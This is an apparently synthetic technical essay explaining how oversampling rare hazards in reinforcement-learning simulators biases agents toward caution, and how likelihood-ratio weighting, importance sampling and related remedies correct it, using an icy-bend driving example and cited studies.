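# Training agents on oversampled rare hazards, with and without likelihood-ratio correction

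## What oversampling a hazard does to training

Oversampling a hazard means training an agent in a simulator where a rare and damaging event happens far more often than it does in the world. Engineers do this for self-driving cars, communication networks and robots. The extra encounters give the agent practice, but the agent also learns from inflated odds, so it tends to be more cautious than the real odds justify. Researchers disagree about whether and how to correct for the inflated odds.

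### Agents, rewards and values

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, to make decisions by trial and error. Everything the agent acts on is its environment, which for a driving agent means the road, the weather and the other cars. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action from what it observes. A reward is a number that scores what just happened, such as a few points for progress along the road or a large negative number for a crash. The agent's goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward (Murphy, *Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). The expected total reward is an average over everything that could happen, weighted by probability, so how often a hazard occurs affects the goal.

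The value of a state or an action is the total future reward the agent expects from it. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, points out that an effective agent chooses by value rather than by immediate reward, which is why many algorithms centre on estimating values accurately. The agent has to estimate these values from episodes. An episode is one complete run at the task, such as a single trip.

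A simulator is a program that stands in for the environment. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the robotaxi company trains its driving software by reinforcement learning in a simulator, with rewards and penalties for the software's actions. Simulated crashes hurt nobody, and engineers can choose which events occur. The simulator that Waymo (2026) introduced can produce a tornado, an elephant, or a broken-down truck blocking the road and facing the wrong way. Recordings of real drives are a poor substitute, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), because recorded traffic doesn't react when the car brakes or swerves, the way vehicles in a proper simulation do.

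### The icy bend

The running example is a self-driving car on a road that is occasionally icy, where the ice is hard to spot in advance. It adapts one from *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) and uses simple numbers so that the reader can follow the whole problem by hand.

A car approaches a bend that may have hidden ice on it. Driving fast earns 10 if there is no ice and −990 if there is. Driving slowly always earns 8. Write *p* for the true frequency, meaning how often the ice is there on the road where the car will actually drive. The value of driving fast is then

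10 × (1 − *p*) − 990 × *p* = 10 − 1000*p*.

Driving fast is worth more on average than driving slowly when 10 − 1000*p* is greater than 8, which happens when *p* is below 0.002, or one trip in five hundred. If the true frequency is 0.001, driving fast is worth 9 and driving slowly is worth 8, so the agent should drive fast. Over a thousand trips, it will hit ice about once and total about 9,000 (999 trips at 10 and one at −990), compared with 8,000 for driving slowly. If that seems reckless, the figure of −990 may be too small for the harm it represents, but that is a separate question from how often ice occurs.

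### Why the true frequency teaches slowly

A fast trip earns either 10 or −990, so the agent has to estimate the expected value of 9 by averaging. After a thousand fast trips, there is about a 37 per cent chance that the agent has met no ice and its average is 10, and another 37 per cent chance that it has met ice once and its average is the correct 9. There is an 18 per cent chance that it has met ice twice, which makes the two speeds look equally good. In the remaining 8 per cent of cases, it has met ice three or more times and wrongly rates slow as better.

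Meeting ice less often than expected is the more dangerous kind of bad luck. If the true frequency were 0.003, driving fast would be worth only 7 and the agent ought to slow down. But after three hundred fast trips, four in ten agents would never have touched ice and would still value driving fast at 10.

Most learning algorithms make matters worse because they keep a running estimate rather than a full average. After each trip they move the old estimate a small fraction of the way towards the latest reward. If the fraction is 0.01, one encounter with ice lowers the estimate for fast driving from 10 to 0, and the agent switches to driving slowly. It then stops gathering evidence about fast trips, so the estimate stays low unless the trainer makes it try them occasionally. For the agent to still prefer driving fast after one patch of ice, the fraction has to be below 0.002, and an agent that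 learns in steps that small needs thousands of trips.

Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, met the same difficulty in a test where a rare event had probability 0.001 at each step. They calculated that an ordinary learner needed about 2,300 steps for a 90 per cent chance of seeing the event even once. The event was well worth seeing. It paid about 10,000 on average where an ordinary step paid about 1, so it supplied roughly ten times as much of the average reward as all the ordinary steps together. (In that test the rare event was a windfall rather than a loss, which makes no difference to the sampling problem.)

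What a learner does with so little evidence depends on chance, but several authors worry most about the learner that ignores the hazard. *FIRE* (Siew, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) studies networks of small servers placed close to their users, where an operator can pay to keep a backup copy of a service in case a server fails. It argues that, at natural failure rates, the learner may conclude that backups are not worth their storage cost. *Fingerprint Policy Optimisation for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Paul, Osborne and Whiteson, 2018) makes a similar point about robots that misjudge their own position and helicopters in unusual winds. An agent that never meets such conditions in training can settle on a policy that is far from the best, and nothing in its data will show this.

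On the icy bend, the noise comes from the rare loss itself. Ordinary trips can also add noise, a problem that Liu and Feng (2022) analyse for neural-network agents in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. Such an agent often improves by following a gradient, an estimate of which small change to the network would raise its reward. Liu and Feng prove that if only a fraction ρ of the samples holds any information about safety, a gradient computed from all the samples has at least 1/ρ times the variance of one that keeps only the informative samples. With ρ at one in a million, a figure they use for driving, the variance is at least a million times higher. The proof assumes that uninformative samples scatter as widely as informative ones, which they think plausible mainly early in training, when the network's settings are still close to random. The exact factor is therefore uncertain,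 but it is much less doubtful that the rarer the event, the more the noise from other samples obscures it.

### Raising the frequency

In a simulator, the trainer can set the frequency of ice to any value, called the training frequency, *q*. At *q* = 0.1, the agent needs only 22 fast trips for a 90 per cent chance of meeting ice, down from 2,300. The altered distribution of events from which the trainer draws episodes is called the proposal distribution, and much driving research amounts to different ways of choosing it. According to *Lamarck's Driving School* (2026), a paper on training strategies for autonomous cars, replaying ordinary traffic, building a curriculum of graded difficulty and pitting the car against an adversary differ mainly in how they construct this distribution.

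With uncorrected oversampling, the agent learns from these episodes as if 0.1 were the true frequency of ice. It finds that driving fast is worth 10 − 1000 × 0.1 = −90, which is accurate for the simulator, so it drives slowly on every trip. On the real road, where ice appears once in a thousand trips, it earns 8 per trip for as long as it operates, when driving fast would average 9. This is excess caution, which means giving up more reward to avoid a hazard than the hazard's true frequency and severity justify.

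Leaving the frequency at 0.001 and raising the loss on ice from 990 to 99,990 would have the same result. A trainer who oversamples a hundredfold without correction in effect treats sliding on ice as about a hundred times as bad as it is under the specified reward, perhaps without meaning to.

Oversampling leads the agent to the wrong choice only when the break-even frequency, here 0.002, lies between the true frequency and the training frequency. If the true frequency were 0.01, fast would be worth 0, slow would be the right choice, and training at 0.1 would lead the agent to it sooner. On this bend, a little more than doubling the frequency of ice flips the agent's choice, and trainers who oversample usually go well beyond that. Liu and Feng describe the same trade-off in models that predict what other road users will do, where overestimating the odds of dangerous behaviour makes the car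 over-conservative and underestimating them makes it fail unexpectedly.

### Skill in a hazard and the price paid to avoid it

So far the car has only chosen its approach speed, before knowing whether there is ice. Suppose it also chooses how to respond once the wheels begin to slip, either by braking hard or by easing off and steering. The better response is the same whether slides happen once in ten trips or once in ten thousand, because by then the car is already sliding. An agent training at *q* = 0.1 learns a hundred times faster how to handle a slide than one training at 0.001, and what it learns is just as correct.

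Oversampling a hazard teaches an agent how to act once the hazard is present and how much to give up to guard against it. The right amount to give up depends directly on how often the hazard occurs, but frequency affects the agent's skill at responding only by changing how much practice it gets. Jiang and colleagues prove more generally that changing how often a condition occurs alters the best policy only where the agent cannot tell from its observations whether the condition holds.

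The two lessons interact. Suppose practice taught the car to recover from some slides, so that its average result on ice at speed improved from −990 to −490. Driving fast would then be worth 10 − 500*p*, and the break-even frequency would rise from 0.002 to 0.004, so the car would be right to drive fast even where ice was somewhat more common. But with uncorrected oversampling at *q* = 0.1, even the more skilful car values driving fast at −40 and stays slow. A car that always takes the bend slowly no longer slides, so it stops getting the practice that was the reason for adding the ice.

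Recent driving research shows that better skill alone can greatly reduce collisions. Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, found that in 95.9 per cent of its collisions in simulated emergencies, the driving model DiffusionDrive had reliably detected the danger but then planned badly. They attribute this to training data in which such emergencies hardly ever occur. Further training on dangerous scenes, generated to target the planner's weaknesses, cut DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 37.5 to 19.2 per cent and SparseDrive's from 28.0 to 12.2 per cent, while leaving normal driving largely intact. I think this is the favourable case, because the car can see these dangers and so has no need to slow down everywhere in case one is there.

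Practice on a hazard builds skill only if the agent can escape it. Adversarial methods that generate crashes can produce situations no driver could escape, and *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) warns that training on these makes a car overly conservative. On the bend, if every response to a slide ends in the same −990, the agent can't tell good steering from bad by its rewards and can learn only to stay away. Liu and Feng add that the agent needs near misses in its data as well as crashes, because only near misses show it what a successful escape looks like.

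### Correct, leave alone or ground

Corrected training multiplies each sample by its likelihood ratio (the event's probability under the true distribution divided by its probability under the proposal) so that the agent's values match the true frequency. Frank and colleagues used this correction to evaluate a fixed policy, and Siew and colleagues extended it to learning one. Uncorrected oversampling omits the correction, which makes the agent more cautious but also better prepared for the hazard. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) describes a related method that trains driving software against an adversary that generates dangerous scenarios, to make it more robust to rare risks. Jiang and colleagues propose grounding, in which the training process chooses which situations the agent practises but draws whatever the agent cannot see from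 the true distribution. On the bend, the car could then practise many slides and still value a fast approach at 9.

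## The case for correcting to the true frequency

Corrected training relies on importance sampling, a statistical method that goes back to Kahn's 1949 work on how neutrons travel through matter. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) illustrates the method by estimating the average height of the crowd at a basketball event where one person in twenty is a professional player. The sample combines the heights of 200 players, taken from public records, with those of 100 people drawn at random from the crowd. A plain average of all 300 is far too high because players make up two-thirds of the sample but only a twentieth of the crowd. Importance sampling corrects this by giving each player less weight, and everyone else more, until the proportions match the crowd's.

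With likelihood-ratio correction, a simulator for training a self-driving car can put ice on one trip in ten while the averages still reflect a road where ice appears on one trip in a thousand.

### Reweighting the bend

Write *P*(*x*) for the true probability of an event *x*, *Q*(*x*) for its probability under the proposal distribution, and *R*(*x*) for the reward that follows. The average reward in the world is the sum of *P*(*x*) × *R*(*x*) over all events. Multiplying and dividing each term by *Q*(*x*) leaves the sum unchanged:

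Σ *P*(*x*) × *R*(*x*) = Σ *Q*(*x*) × [*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)] × *R*(*x*).

The right-hand side is also an average, but over events drawn from the proposal *Q*, and the bracket is the likelihood ratio. A trainer can therefore draw episodes from *Q*, multiply each reward by its likelihood ratio and take the mean. This estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, as long as *Q* gives a nonzero probability to every event that contributes to the sum.

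On the icy bend, with *p* at 0.001 and *q* at 0.1, an icy trip gets the weight 0.001/0.1 = 0.01, and a clear trip gets 0.999/0.9 = 1.11. The reward of −990 for fast driving on ice becomes −9.9, and the reward of 10 on a clear road becomes 11.1. The average over the simulator's trips is

0.1 × (−9.9) + 0.9 × 11.1 = 9,

which is the true value of driving fast. Without the weights, the same trips average −90.

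Oversampling with correction reduces noise, though training at the true frequency would also give the correct answer. Noise is usually measured by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. At the true frequency, the variance of one fast trip is 0.999 × 1² + 0.001 × 999² = 999, and nearly all of it comes from the one trip in a thousand that meets ice. With oversampling and weights, it is 0.9 × 2.1² + 0.1 × 18.9², or about 40, so the corrected learner needs about a twenty-fifth as many trips for the same precision. To get its typical error down to 0.5, half the gap between driving fast and driving slowly, it needs about 160 fast trips, while a learner trained at the true frequency needs about 4,000.

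Training on too much ice raises the variance again. At a training frequency of 0.9, clear trips become scarce and each carries a weight of 9.99, which pushes the variance back up to about 918. *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (2026) treats choosing a low-variance proposal as the method's key design problem. Frank's master's thesis (2009) gives an exact solution, which is sampling each event in proportion to its true probability times the size of its reward. Ice contributes 0.001 × 990 = 0.99 and a clear road 0.999 × 10 = 9.99, so the best training frequency for ice is 0.99/10.98, or about 0.09, close to the 0.1 in the running example.

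If all the contributions have the same sign, the best proposal eliminates the noise. Suppose the trainer records how far each fast trip's reward falls short of 10, instead of the reward itself. Only icy trips fall short, by 1,000 each, so the best simulator puts ice on every trip. After the likelihood-ratio correction, each trip contributes 0.001 × 1,000 = 1, so a single trip gives the value of driving fast as 10 − 1 = 9. Constructing this proposal exactly requires the sum of the contributions, which is close to what the trainer is trying to find, so practical algorithms estimate the sum as they run.

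### Learning values from oversampled failures

Frank and colleagues built such an algorithm for tasks that run over many steps. At each step, with probability 1 − *p*, the environment makes a normal transition, which depends on the agent's action. With probability *p*, a rare transition takes the agent into a set of rare states whatever it does, as when a cable fails in a telephone network. Normal transitions never lead into those states. The rare states must also make a large difference to the agent's value, so harmless rare events don't count.

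The simulator changes only the probability of a rare transition, from *p* to *q*. A rare transition then has the weight *p*/*q* and a normal one has (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*). The probabilities of where each kind of transition leads cancel in these ratios, so the trainer doesn't need to know them. An earlier method by Ahamed, Borkar and Juneja required the trainer to know every transition probability and be able to change it, which is hard to arrange in a realistic simulator.

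The weight depends on the state the agent lands in, because landing in a rare state means that a rare transition has just happened. The 2008 paper prints the formula for the weight with the current state instead, so a programmer who copied it literally would apply the correction one step late. The algorithm in Frank's thesis and the version by Siew and colleagues both use the next state.

Frank and colleagues then put the weight into temporal-difference learning, a standard way to estimate values from one step at a time. Let *V*(*s*) be the current estimate for state *s*. The agent receives a reward *r* and arrives in state *s′*, so its new evidence about *s* is *r* + γ*V*(*s′*), where the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The ordinary method moves *V*(*s*) a fraction α of the way towards this evidence. The corrected method first multiplies the evidence by the weight *w*:

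*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + α × [*w* × (*r* + γ*V*(*s′*)) − *V*(*s*)].

The bend has only one step, so *V*(*s′*) is zero. With α at 0.01, the single patch of ice that took the estimate for fast driving from 10 to 0 now lowers it only to 9.8. (Multiplying the whole bracket by *w* would also be correct on average, because the weights average 1. On the bend it would be quieter still, with a variance of about 11 near the right answer instead of 40.)

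The algorithm also chooses *q*, starting from one half. For each state it keeps two running estimates, both at the true frequency: *T* is the part of the state's value that comes from rare transitions, and *U* is the part that comes from normal ones. After each step it sets *q* to |*T*| / (|*T*| + |*U*|). On the bend, *T* would settle at −0.99 and *U* at 9.99, which gives the ideal *q* of 0.09.

A limit δ keeps the hazard's training frequency *q* between δ and 1 − δ. At *q* = 0 the hazard would vanish from training, at *q* = 1 the ordinary steps would vanish, and close to either end some of the weights become very large. Frank's thesis recommends setting δ to a tenth of the smallest true frequency. If the hazard's true frequency *p* is 0.001, this caps the weight of a rare transition at 10 and that of a normal one at about 10,000. The weights can still be large, but they are finite, which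 is enough for the proof that the estimates converge to the true values of a fixed policy, given the usual conditions on the step size.

Frank and colleagues first tried the method on the small random problems with the one-in-a-thousand windfall. Each problem had ten ordinary states and one rare state. The ordinary learner took 2,300 steps for each step of the corrected learner, so over the plotted period it saw 11.5 million transitions against the corrected learner's 5,000. The corrected learner was still more accurate over 70 runs. It also did about as well as the method of Ahamed and colleagues, which was given full knowledge of the transition probabilities and full control over them.

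The larger test was a telecommunications network that joined ten North American cities with nine links. The links formed a tree, so any broken link cut some cities off, and the penalties for undelivered traffic were far larger than the revenue from delivering it. The algorithm settled on a simulator in which some link failed on 15.5 per cent of days, so each link broke about every 54 days instead of at the true rate of about once in four years. Its estimate of the network's value levelled off within 2,000 simulated ten-year episodes, while the ordinary learner's estimate was still swinging widely. On longer runs the ordinary learner arrived at the same value. Since the two learners had trained on very different failure rates, that agreement is good evidence that the weights corrected for the oversampling.

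All of this assumes that *p* is known. Frank and colleagues were considering cases such as equipment with a published failure rate, and they expected that learning *p* from data would be difficult. Paul and colleagues also assume that the trainer knows the true distribution of conditions. *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (2025) argues that in practice engineers do not know the exact distribution of states in either the real world or the simulator. This matters less for Frank and colleagues, who need one number rather than a whole distribution, but that number can still be wrong. Nine links that each fail once in 1,460 days should produce a failure on about 0.6 per cent of days, and their paper gives 0.9 per cent. An error in *p* carries over into the weights, and how much harm it does depends on whether *p* is too high or too low.

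### Learning a policy as well

An accurate value for a fixed policy is useful, but the trainer usually wants a better policy. Frank's thesis let an agent build the ten-city network itself, with the same correction. The corrected agent learned no faster than an ordinary one that met failures at their natural rate, and its results varied only slightly less. Frank attributes this to the agent first building far more links than it needed and then pruning them. One broken link stops no traffic in a densely connected network, so the failures were harmless during most of the training, and oversampling helps only while the agent is trying policies that the hazard can hurt.

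Siew and colleagues later proved that the corrected method converges to the best policy even though the policy changes throughout training. Their learner uses Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state, with the same weights. The proof relies on the fact that a transition's simulated probability times its weight equals its true probability, whatever the current value of *q*. The algorithm can therefore keep adjusting *q* without changing the learning target, which is the best policy for the true failure rate.

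The test by Siew and colleagues shows that a corrected agent can still be cautious. In the smaller version, with three servers, a failure had a true frequency of 0.01 and a cost of 4,000, while ordinary delays cost between 2 and 10. Going without a backup therefore cost 40 per time slot on average, several times the cost of a delay. The corrected agent learned to keep a backup on a different server from the main service. When tested at the true failure rate, it had a lower average cost than agents trained without oversampling, although its storage costs were higher in normal times.

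*OFFER* (Ciosek and Whiteson, 2017) extended the correction to policy gradients and removed the need to name the hazard in advance. An engineer may be able to set the wind in a helicopter simulator but not know which winds matter for choosing between policies, so OFFER searches for them. It alternates between two steps. In the first, the agent runs an episode under the current proposal, and the algorithm multiplies the resulting gradient by the likelihood ratio of the whole episode before updating the policy. In the second, the algorithm adjusts the proposal to reduce the variance of that gradient. The agent's action probabilities are the same under both distributions and cancel, so the ratio reflects only what the trainer changed. The ratio is a product over all the steps, which can cause problems in long episodes.

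Under Ciosek and Whiteson's assumptions, the policy converges to a local optimum for the true environment with any proposal that leaves out no possible event, and a bad proposal only slows convergence. They also had to give each policy parameter its own step size, because when rare episodes carry penalties a thousand times larger than normal ones, a step size that suits one kind of episode is far too large or too small for the other.

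One test of OFFER used mountain car, a standard exercise in which a car must learn when to drive forwards and when to reverse to get out of a valley. In one episode out of a hundred, the landscape shifted to the right and every penalty was 1,000 times as large. In the first version, the agent could see which kind of episode it was in and learn a separate policy for each. OFFER learned to sample the rare event with a probability of about 0.8. The comparison agent, trained at the true frequency, improved on normal episodes, but its overall score hardly moved because normal episodes contribute so little to it.

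In the second version, the agent could not see which kind of episode it was in, so it needed one policy for both. The right compromise depends on both the true frequency and the size of the penalties, as with the right speed on the icy bend. OFFER's training frequency settled at about 0.9, and it again did much better than the comparison agent. It lagged on normal episodes at first but soon caught up, since much of what it learned in the rare episodes was useful in the normal ones.

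Sampling rare episodes at a rate as high as 0.9 is reasonable because, if both kinds of episode lasted equally long, the rare ones would supply about 91 per cent of the average penalty, and sampling in proportion to contribution would choose 0.91. At 0.9, a rare episode has the weight 0.01/0.9, so its thousandfold penalty counts as about 11. A normal episode has the weight 0.99/0.1, so its penalty of 1 counts as 9.9. An episode of either kind therefore has about the same influence on the agent, which keeps the noise down.

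Two further tests made the search harder. In the first, the rare event happened only if two triggers coincided, and the simulator also had settings for slippery and jittery conditions that mattered much less. OFFER raised the probability of both triggers, while its values for the other settings varied from run to run. In the second, a simulated robot arm had to reach a target near a wall that was occasionally much closer than usual. OFFER learned to avoid the wall at both distances, and the comparison agent never solved the task.

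### Later uses

The correction is also used in finance. Daluiso, Pinciroli and colleagues (2023), in *CVA Hedging by Risk-Averse Stochastic-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to protect a bank against a trading partner's default by trading currency and contracts that pay out if the partner defaults. In a batch of 500 simulated episodes, about three would naturally contain a default. They put exactly 15 or exactly 100 in each batch, averaged the episodes with and without a default separately, and weighted the two averages by their true probabilities. Fixing the number of defaults also removes a source of noise. In the icy bend example, it would remove all the noise, because every icy trip at speed earns −990 and every clear one earns 10.

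This study is especially relevant because the agent's objective has a separate term for risk. The agent maximises its average profit minus β times the volatility of its profits, where the bank chooses β. Daluiso and colleagues trained agents at ten values of β, from 10 to 30,000, and tested them on 20,000 fresh episodes. Without oversampling, the agents' balance between cost and volatility varied erratically as β rose. With 15 defaults per batch, the results formed a smooth curve, and the agents scored better on their objective at eight of the ten values. With 100 defaults, they scored better at nine of the ten, but a couple of the agents landed well off the curve, and Daluiso and colleagues thought such a large distortion unwise. In these experiments, β controlled the balance between cost and volatility reliably only when the agent saw enough defaults in training to learn what they cost.

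Other work uses the same identity to measure rare events rather than train on them. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, treat nature as an adversary that learns to find an agent's failures, then weight the failures it finds to estimate their true frequency. They report a smaller bias with orders of magnitude fewer samples than competing methods. Zhao and Chen (2025), in *When Machine Learning Meets Importance Sampling*, estimate rare events in chains of queues. The weights for whole histories vary so much that they replace them with a single ratio for the system's long-run state. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the identity to text that a language model produces too rarely for ordinary sampling to find.

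Frank, Ciosek and Whiteson, Siew and Daluiso all compared corrected training with training at or near the true frequency, and none of them included an agent that trained on oversampled hazards without weights. Their results show that oversampling with correction beats leaving hazards rare, but not how much of the gain comes from the correction. In the server test, for example, an uncorrected agent would probably have bought the backup too, because a backup is worth its price even at the true failure rate.

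### Where the attitude to risk belongs

The argument for the weights is therefore partly one of principle. Unlike methods that build risk aversion into the goal, Ciosek and Whiteson's OFFER tries only to maximise the ordinary expected reward more efficiently. An agent trained this way is as cautious as its objective makes it, and a developer who wants more caution can add it to the objective, where others can see and dispute it. The papers keep sampling separate from the objective more than they argue for doing so, but their results provide most of the support for this approach.

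The training frequency that makes learning fastest is unrelated to how careful the agent should be. Frank and colleagues' algorithm broke network links 27 times as often as they really fail. OFFER made its rare event 80 times as frequent in one version of mountain car and 90 times in the other, though the penalties and true odds were the same in both. These frequencies came from minimising noise. Without the weights, they would also determine how seriously the agent takes the event, though nobody chose them for that purpose. An engineer who later changed the training frequency to save computing time would then also change how the agent behaves once deployed.

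Uncorrected oversampling can also make an agent reckless rather than cautious. In Frank and colleagues' random problems, where the rare event was a large reward, an average step was actually worth about 11. At a training frequency of 0.1, an uncorrected learner would estimate its value at about 1,000 and could take foolish risks to keep going.

When there is more than one hazard, oversampling one can lead the agent to take a greater risk with another. Suppose the car can avoid the icy bend by taking a detour, where a flood with the same penalty as the ice occurs on three trips in a thousand. At the true frequencies, the average penalty per trip is about 1 for the ice and 3 for the flood, so the bend is the better route. If the simulator puts ice on one trip in ten but does not oversample the flood, the average penalty for the ice appears to be about 100. The car then takes the detour and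 has three times as many accidents as it would on the bend. A trainer could avoid this by oversampling both hazards by the same factor, but the best factor for learning is rarely the same for two hazards.

Someone still has to choose a number to keep the two decisions separate. Siew and colleagues give each user a risk tolerance between 0 and 1, which sets how often the system follows a policy trained to ignore failures instead of the corrected one. The setting is easy to see and can be changed without retraining, but it can only make the system less careful than the true odds warrant. The policy that ignores failures was also poor. It moved services almost at random, so a higher tolerance didn't reliably save money even when nothing failed.

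In the icy bend example, a developer who wants more caution has better options than leaving the oversampling uncorrected. If −990 understates the harm of a slide, raising the loss above 1,990 makes slow driving the better choice at the true frequency of 0.001. A developer who dislikes unpredictability itself could follow Daluiso and colleagues and subtract β times the variance. Fast driving then scores 9 − 999β and slow driving, which never varies, scores 8, so the car slows down once β passes about 0.001. A colleague can look at either figure and question it, for instance by asking whether a slide is really twice as bad as the specification assumes. Uncorrected training at *q* = 0.1 exaggerates the frequency of slides a hundredfold, and that exaggeration appears nowhere in the objective.

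## Whether the correction works in long episodes and neural networks

The likelihood ratio quickly gives the right answer on a single icy bend, but there are two practical objections to relying on it elsewhere. In a long episode the weights multiply, and their product can vary so much that nearly all the data is wasted. In a neural network, a small weight may slow learning from the example it applies to, or may stop having any effect after enough training.

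### How weights multiply

Suppose a trip has a hundred bends, and each is icy with probability 0.001 on the real road and 0.1 in the simulator, independently of the others. A method that scores whole trips has to weight each trip by the product of its hundred likelihood ratios. On the real road, about nine trips in ten meet no ice. In the simulator, the average trip meets ice on ten bends, and only about one trip in 38,000 meets none. An ice-free trip has a weight of about 34,000, while a trip with ten icy bends has a weight of about 10⁻¹⁶.

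The usual measure of the waste is the mean square of the weights. Weights average 1, so their mean square is 1 when they are all equal and grows as the result depends more on a few samples. Dividing the number of samples by the mean square gives roughly the equivalent number of unweighted samples. For one bend the mean square is 0.001²/0.1 + 0.999²/0.9 = 1.109. For *T* bends it is 1.109 to the power *T*, or about 31,000 after a hundred bends, so a million simulated trips are worth about 32 unweighted ones.

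This gauge ignores the rewards, so it leaves out the benefit of seeing more ice. On the single bend it shows a loss of 10 per cent, although oversampling cut the noise there by a factor of 25. But that gain is tiny compared with a factor of 31,000.

A lower training frequency avoids most of the damage:

| Training frequency per bend | Icy bends per simulated trip | Mean square weight | What 1,000 trips are worth |
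|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.2 | 1.05 | 950 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 2.3 | 440 |
| 0.02 | 2 | 6.2 | 160 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 139 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 31,000 | 0.03 |

How well the correction works depends on how many hazards the simulator puts into an average episode. Simulating ten times the natural amount of ice loses a little over half the data, which may be acceptable, but simulating a hundred times the natural amount loses practically all of it.

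The trainer can do better by deciding before each trip whether it will contain ice. Suppose half the simulated trips have at least one icy bend and half have none, with everything else drawn at the true odds. The weights are 0.19 for icy trips and 1.81 for the rest, and the mean squared weight is 1.66. No weight can exceed 2, however long the trip. Ciosek and Whiteson's mountain car experiment and Daluiso's default simulations used a similar method, oversampling an event that happens once per episode. The trainer needs to know the true probability of an icy trip, which is easy to work out when the car's actions don't affect where the ice is and much harder when they do.

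Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, simulated one car following another for 100 time steps and estimated how often its obstacle detector would fail for long enough to cause a crash. A naive fifty-fifty proposal produced 77 crashes in 100 runs, but the weights, which are long products of likelihood ratios, gave a crash probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁸. With 1,000 runs the estimate was about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴, some 18,000 times higher. They then trained a proposal that varied with the distance between the cars. It produced fewer crashes, 52 in 100 runs, but they were more plausible, and the estimate was 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. The naive estimates are correct on average, but almost all of that average comes from runs too rare to ever be seen, so in practice the estimates are far too low.

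### Taming the weights without bias

Frank's algorithm and its successors avoid the long product because each one-step update needs the weight of only one transition. The estimate for the next state already includes the corrections for everything after it. Xu and colleagues used the same one-step weight when estimating how often an agent fails and, like Frank, limited the proposal to keep the weights finite. Limiting the proposal leaves the weights exact, so it adds no bias. In a small grid world where the agent failed about four times in a thousand, their method settled after about 8,900 steps, compared with 78,300 for plain simulation. However, an error in one state's estimate spreads to the states before it until further training removes it.

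Policy-gradient methods such as OFFER usually work with whole episodes, so they have fewer ways to avoid this problem. Per-decision weights help a little. They multiply each reward only by the ratios up to that point, and the result is still unbiased because later events cannot change a reward the agent has already received. In the hundred-bend example, the mean square of the weight is only 2.8 for the tenth reward but still 31,000 for the hundredth. Discounting later rewards limits the effect of these large weights, and with a discount factor below about 0.95 per step, the rewards shrink faster than the noise in their weights grows.

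### Remedies that bring back some bias

The other remedies reduce noise but introduce some error in the average. When the simulator oversamples a hazard, most of them bias the agent towards caution.

Self-normalised weighting divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of samples. This biases the estimate. The bias disappears as data accumulate, but it can be large with little data. After one fast trip round the icy bend, the weight cancels out and the estimate is just the reward, which averages −90, as in uncorrected oversampling. The estimate averages 7.4 after three trips and 8.9 after ten, close to the true 9.

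On the hundred-bend trip, the same bias is much harder to get rid of. In about 72 per cent of batches of 1,000 simulated trips, every trip has at least two icy bends. Self-normalised weights then imply an average of at least two icy bends per trip, when the true average is one in every ten trips. That puts the frequency of ice at 0.02 or more per bend, well above the break-even of 0.002, so a car acting on that estimate would slow down at every bend. In those same batches, ordinary weights put the average amount of ice per trip at about a tenth of the true figure, and only the occasional batch with an enormous weight brings the long-run average back up. A trainer who penalises the agent for its losses with ordinary weights and sees only a few batches will therefore usually make it too bold.

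Truncation caps the weights, which reduces the influence of whatever the simulator shows too rarely, in this case clear road. With a cap of 1 on the single bend, icy trips keep their weight of 0.01, clear trips drop from 1.11 to 1, and the value of driving fast falls from 9 to 8.01. But if the extra ice makes some other hazard ten times rarer in the simulator than in the world, that hazard's samples need a weight of 10. A cap of 1 would then make the agent treat that hazard as ten times rarer than it is, and so err towards recklessness.

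Smoothing raises each weight to a power between 0 and 1, where 1 gives full correction and 0 gives none. With a power of one half, the icy bend's weights become 0.1 and 1.05, and after rescaling the agent learns as if ice had a frequency of about 0.01, ten times the true value. It then values driving fast at about −0.4 and takes the bend slowly. Innes and Ramamoorthy smoothed their weights only while searching for a good proposal and used the full weights for the final estimate, so smoothing affected their sampling efficiency without changing the quantity they were estimating.

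Short windows multiply the ratios over only a few steps, and over ten bends the mean square of the product is 2.8. However, each window starts in a state that the simulator reached with extra ice, perhaps with a damaged car or a late schedule. The weights no longer account for that, which also exaggerates the hazard. Any loss that arrives after the window closes is missing from the estimate unless a value estimate replaces it, and this omission makes the hazard look less harmful.

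Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) compared several of these remedies in training in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*. Their agents were simulated walking and running robots, controlled by small neural networks and trained for two million steps. They used the weights to estimate, from runs without an attacker, how badly a robot would do if an attacker distorted its sensor readings. To keep the weights moderate, they strengthened the imagined attack gradually and used short windows. In general, robots trained with self-normalised weights withstood attacks better than those trained with truncated per-decision weights, particularly when the attacks were strongest. Combining the two methods gave the most consistent results.

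So in this test, reducing the noise was worth some bias. That bias was probably in the opposite direction from the bias on the icy road, because self-normalised estimates are biased towards the conditions the data came from, and Andam and colleagues' data came from ordinary conditions.

### Whether a neural network obeys its weights

In a neural network, a sample's weight multiplies its gradient. If ice appears in a tenth of the samples with a weight of 0.01, its average effect on the gradient is therefore the same as if it appeared in a thousandth of the samples with a weight of about 1. The correction removes the exaggerated odds of ice, but it can also remove the extra influence that would have taught the car to steer out of a slide.

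One-step methods apply the weight of 0.01 to the transition into the slide. Later transitions, while the car is sliding, have weights close to 1 unless it hits more ice, so the car still learns from every slide at nearly full strength. A whole-episode weight shrinks every update from an icy trip, including those that teach the car to steer.

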